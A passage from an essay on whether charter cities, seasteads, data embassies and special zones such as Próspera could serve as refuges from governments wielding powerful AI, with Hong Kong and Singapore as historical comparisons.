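Saudi Arabia published a more radical draft law that April, which would let foreign governments keep data centres in the kingdom under their own law. Estonia already has such a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of its most important government records. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it without Estonia's permission. A data embassy could help preserve a country's records, or even its AI models, after an invasion. It would not give the country's citizens anywhere to live, and the host could still cut off the electricity.

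### Could a new place work as an exit?

None of these places can help people whose own government won't let them leave. Those who can leave may still be refused entry, because the host country normally controls the border. Próspera's law also required at least 90 per cent of workers to be Honduran, so at most 350 of 3,500 jobs could have gone to foreigners. The Network School's cheapest place cost about $18,000 a year, more than most of the world's people can afford.

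Residents of a zone are about as safe as the host country makes them. Honduran law still allowed extradition from the zones, so a dissident in Próspera would have needed Honduras to refuse a request from her home government. Romer's guarantor country could offer better protection, but only if it was willing to confront the host and perhaps an AI power. A private company's lawyers and guards could do little against a navy.

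The main strength of new places is that they can offer different rules. They can adopt another country's commercial law in a few months, and a seastead could in principle choose all its rules. But differences in business regulation matter less to someone fleeing censorship or surveillance, and a new city would probably buy its AI from the same suppliers as everyone else.

A seastead would need a lot of power to run its own AI. About 60,000 leading chips need roughly 100 megawatts. If solar panels averaged a fifth of their maximum output, the seastead would need 500 megawatts of them. At 200 watts per square metre, they would cover 2.5 square kilometres of sea, and the seastead would also need batteries for the night. It would still need an exporter's permission to get the chips, and its network cable would have to come ashore in a country that could disconnect it.

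A few hundred departures would hardly affect the government left behind, unless they included people it badly needed. New places could therefore put little pressure on it, but they might still preserve other ways of living. If a host has a 5 per cent chance each year of closing its zone, the zone has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. With ten such zones in different countries, the chance that at least one lasts that long would be 55 per cent if the risks were independent. They would not be fully independent if two AI poles could press all ten hosts at once, but the better odds that one survives are still the strongest case for founding many small places instead of one ideal city.

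### What protected Hong Kong and Singapore

Supporters of new cities can fairly point out that a small place can have a large effect. Hong Kong gave refuge to a huge number of people, and until 1980 it usually let people from mainland China stay if they managed to reach the city. People in Guangdong could also see from Hong Kong's example how much richer they might be, and much of Shenzhen's investment later came from Hong Kong.

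Britain ruled Hong Kong but could not have held it against a determined Chinese attack. China left it alone largely because the colony earned it foreign currency and connected it to world trade. In 1984 Britain and China signed a treaty in which China promised to keep Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for 50 years after its return in 1997. By 2020 Hong Kong mattered much less to China's economy, and Beijing broke the promise after 23 years by imposing a national security law that ended open opposition there.

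Singapore has kept its independence. It introduced conscription in 1967, and since 1971 it has had a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia. It has also made itself useful as a port and financial centre to countries that distrust one another. To rely less on Malaysia for water, it built plants that recycle waste water and remove salt from seawater.

Singapore influenced China too. Deng visited in 1978 and later praised its social order, and China has sent thousands of officials there for training in how a dominant party could combine strict order with rapid growth. Rulers are therefore most likely to copy a small place when its example suits them, so such examples are a weak protection against a ruler who wants to make his own values permanent.

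Singapore could make treaties and raise an army because it was a sovereign state. It became one in 1965 only because Malaysia expelled it, and few governments would expel a profitable zone.
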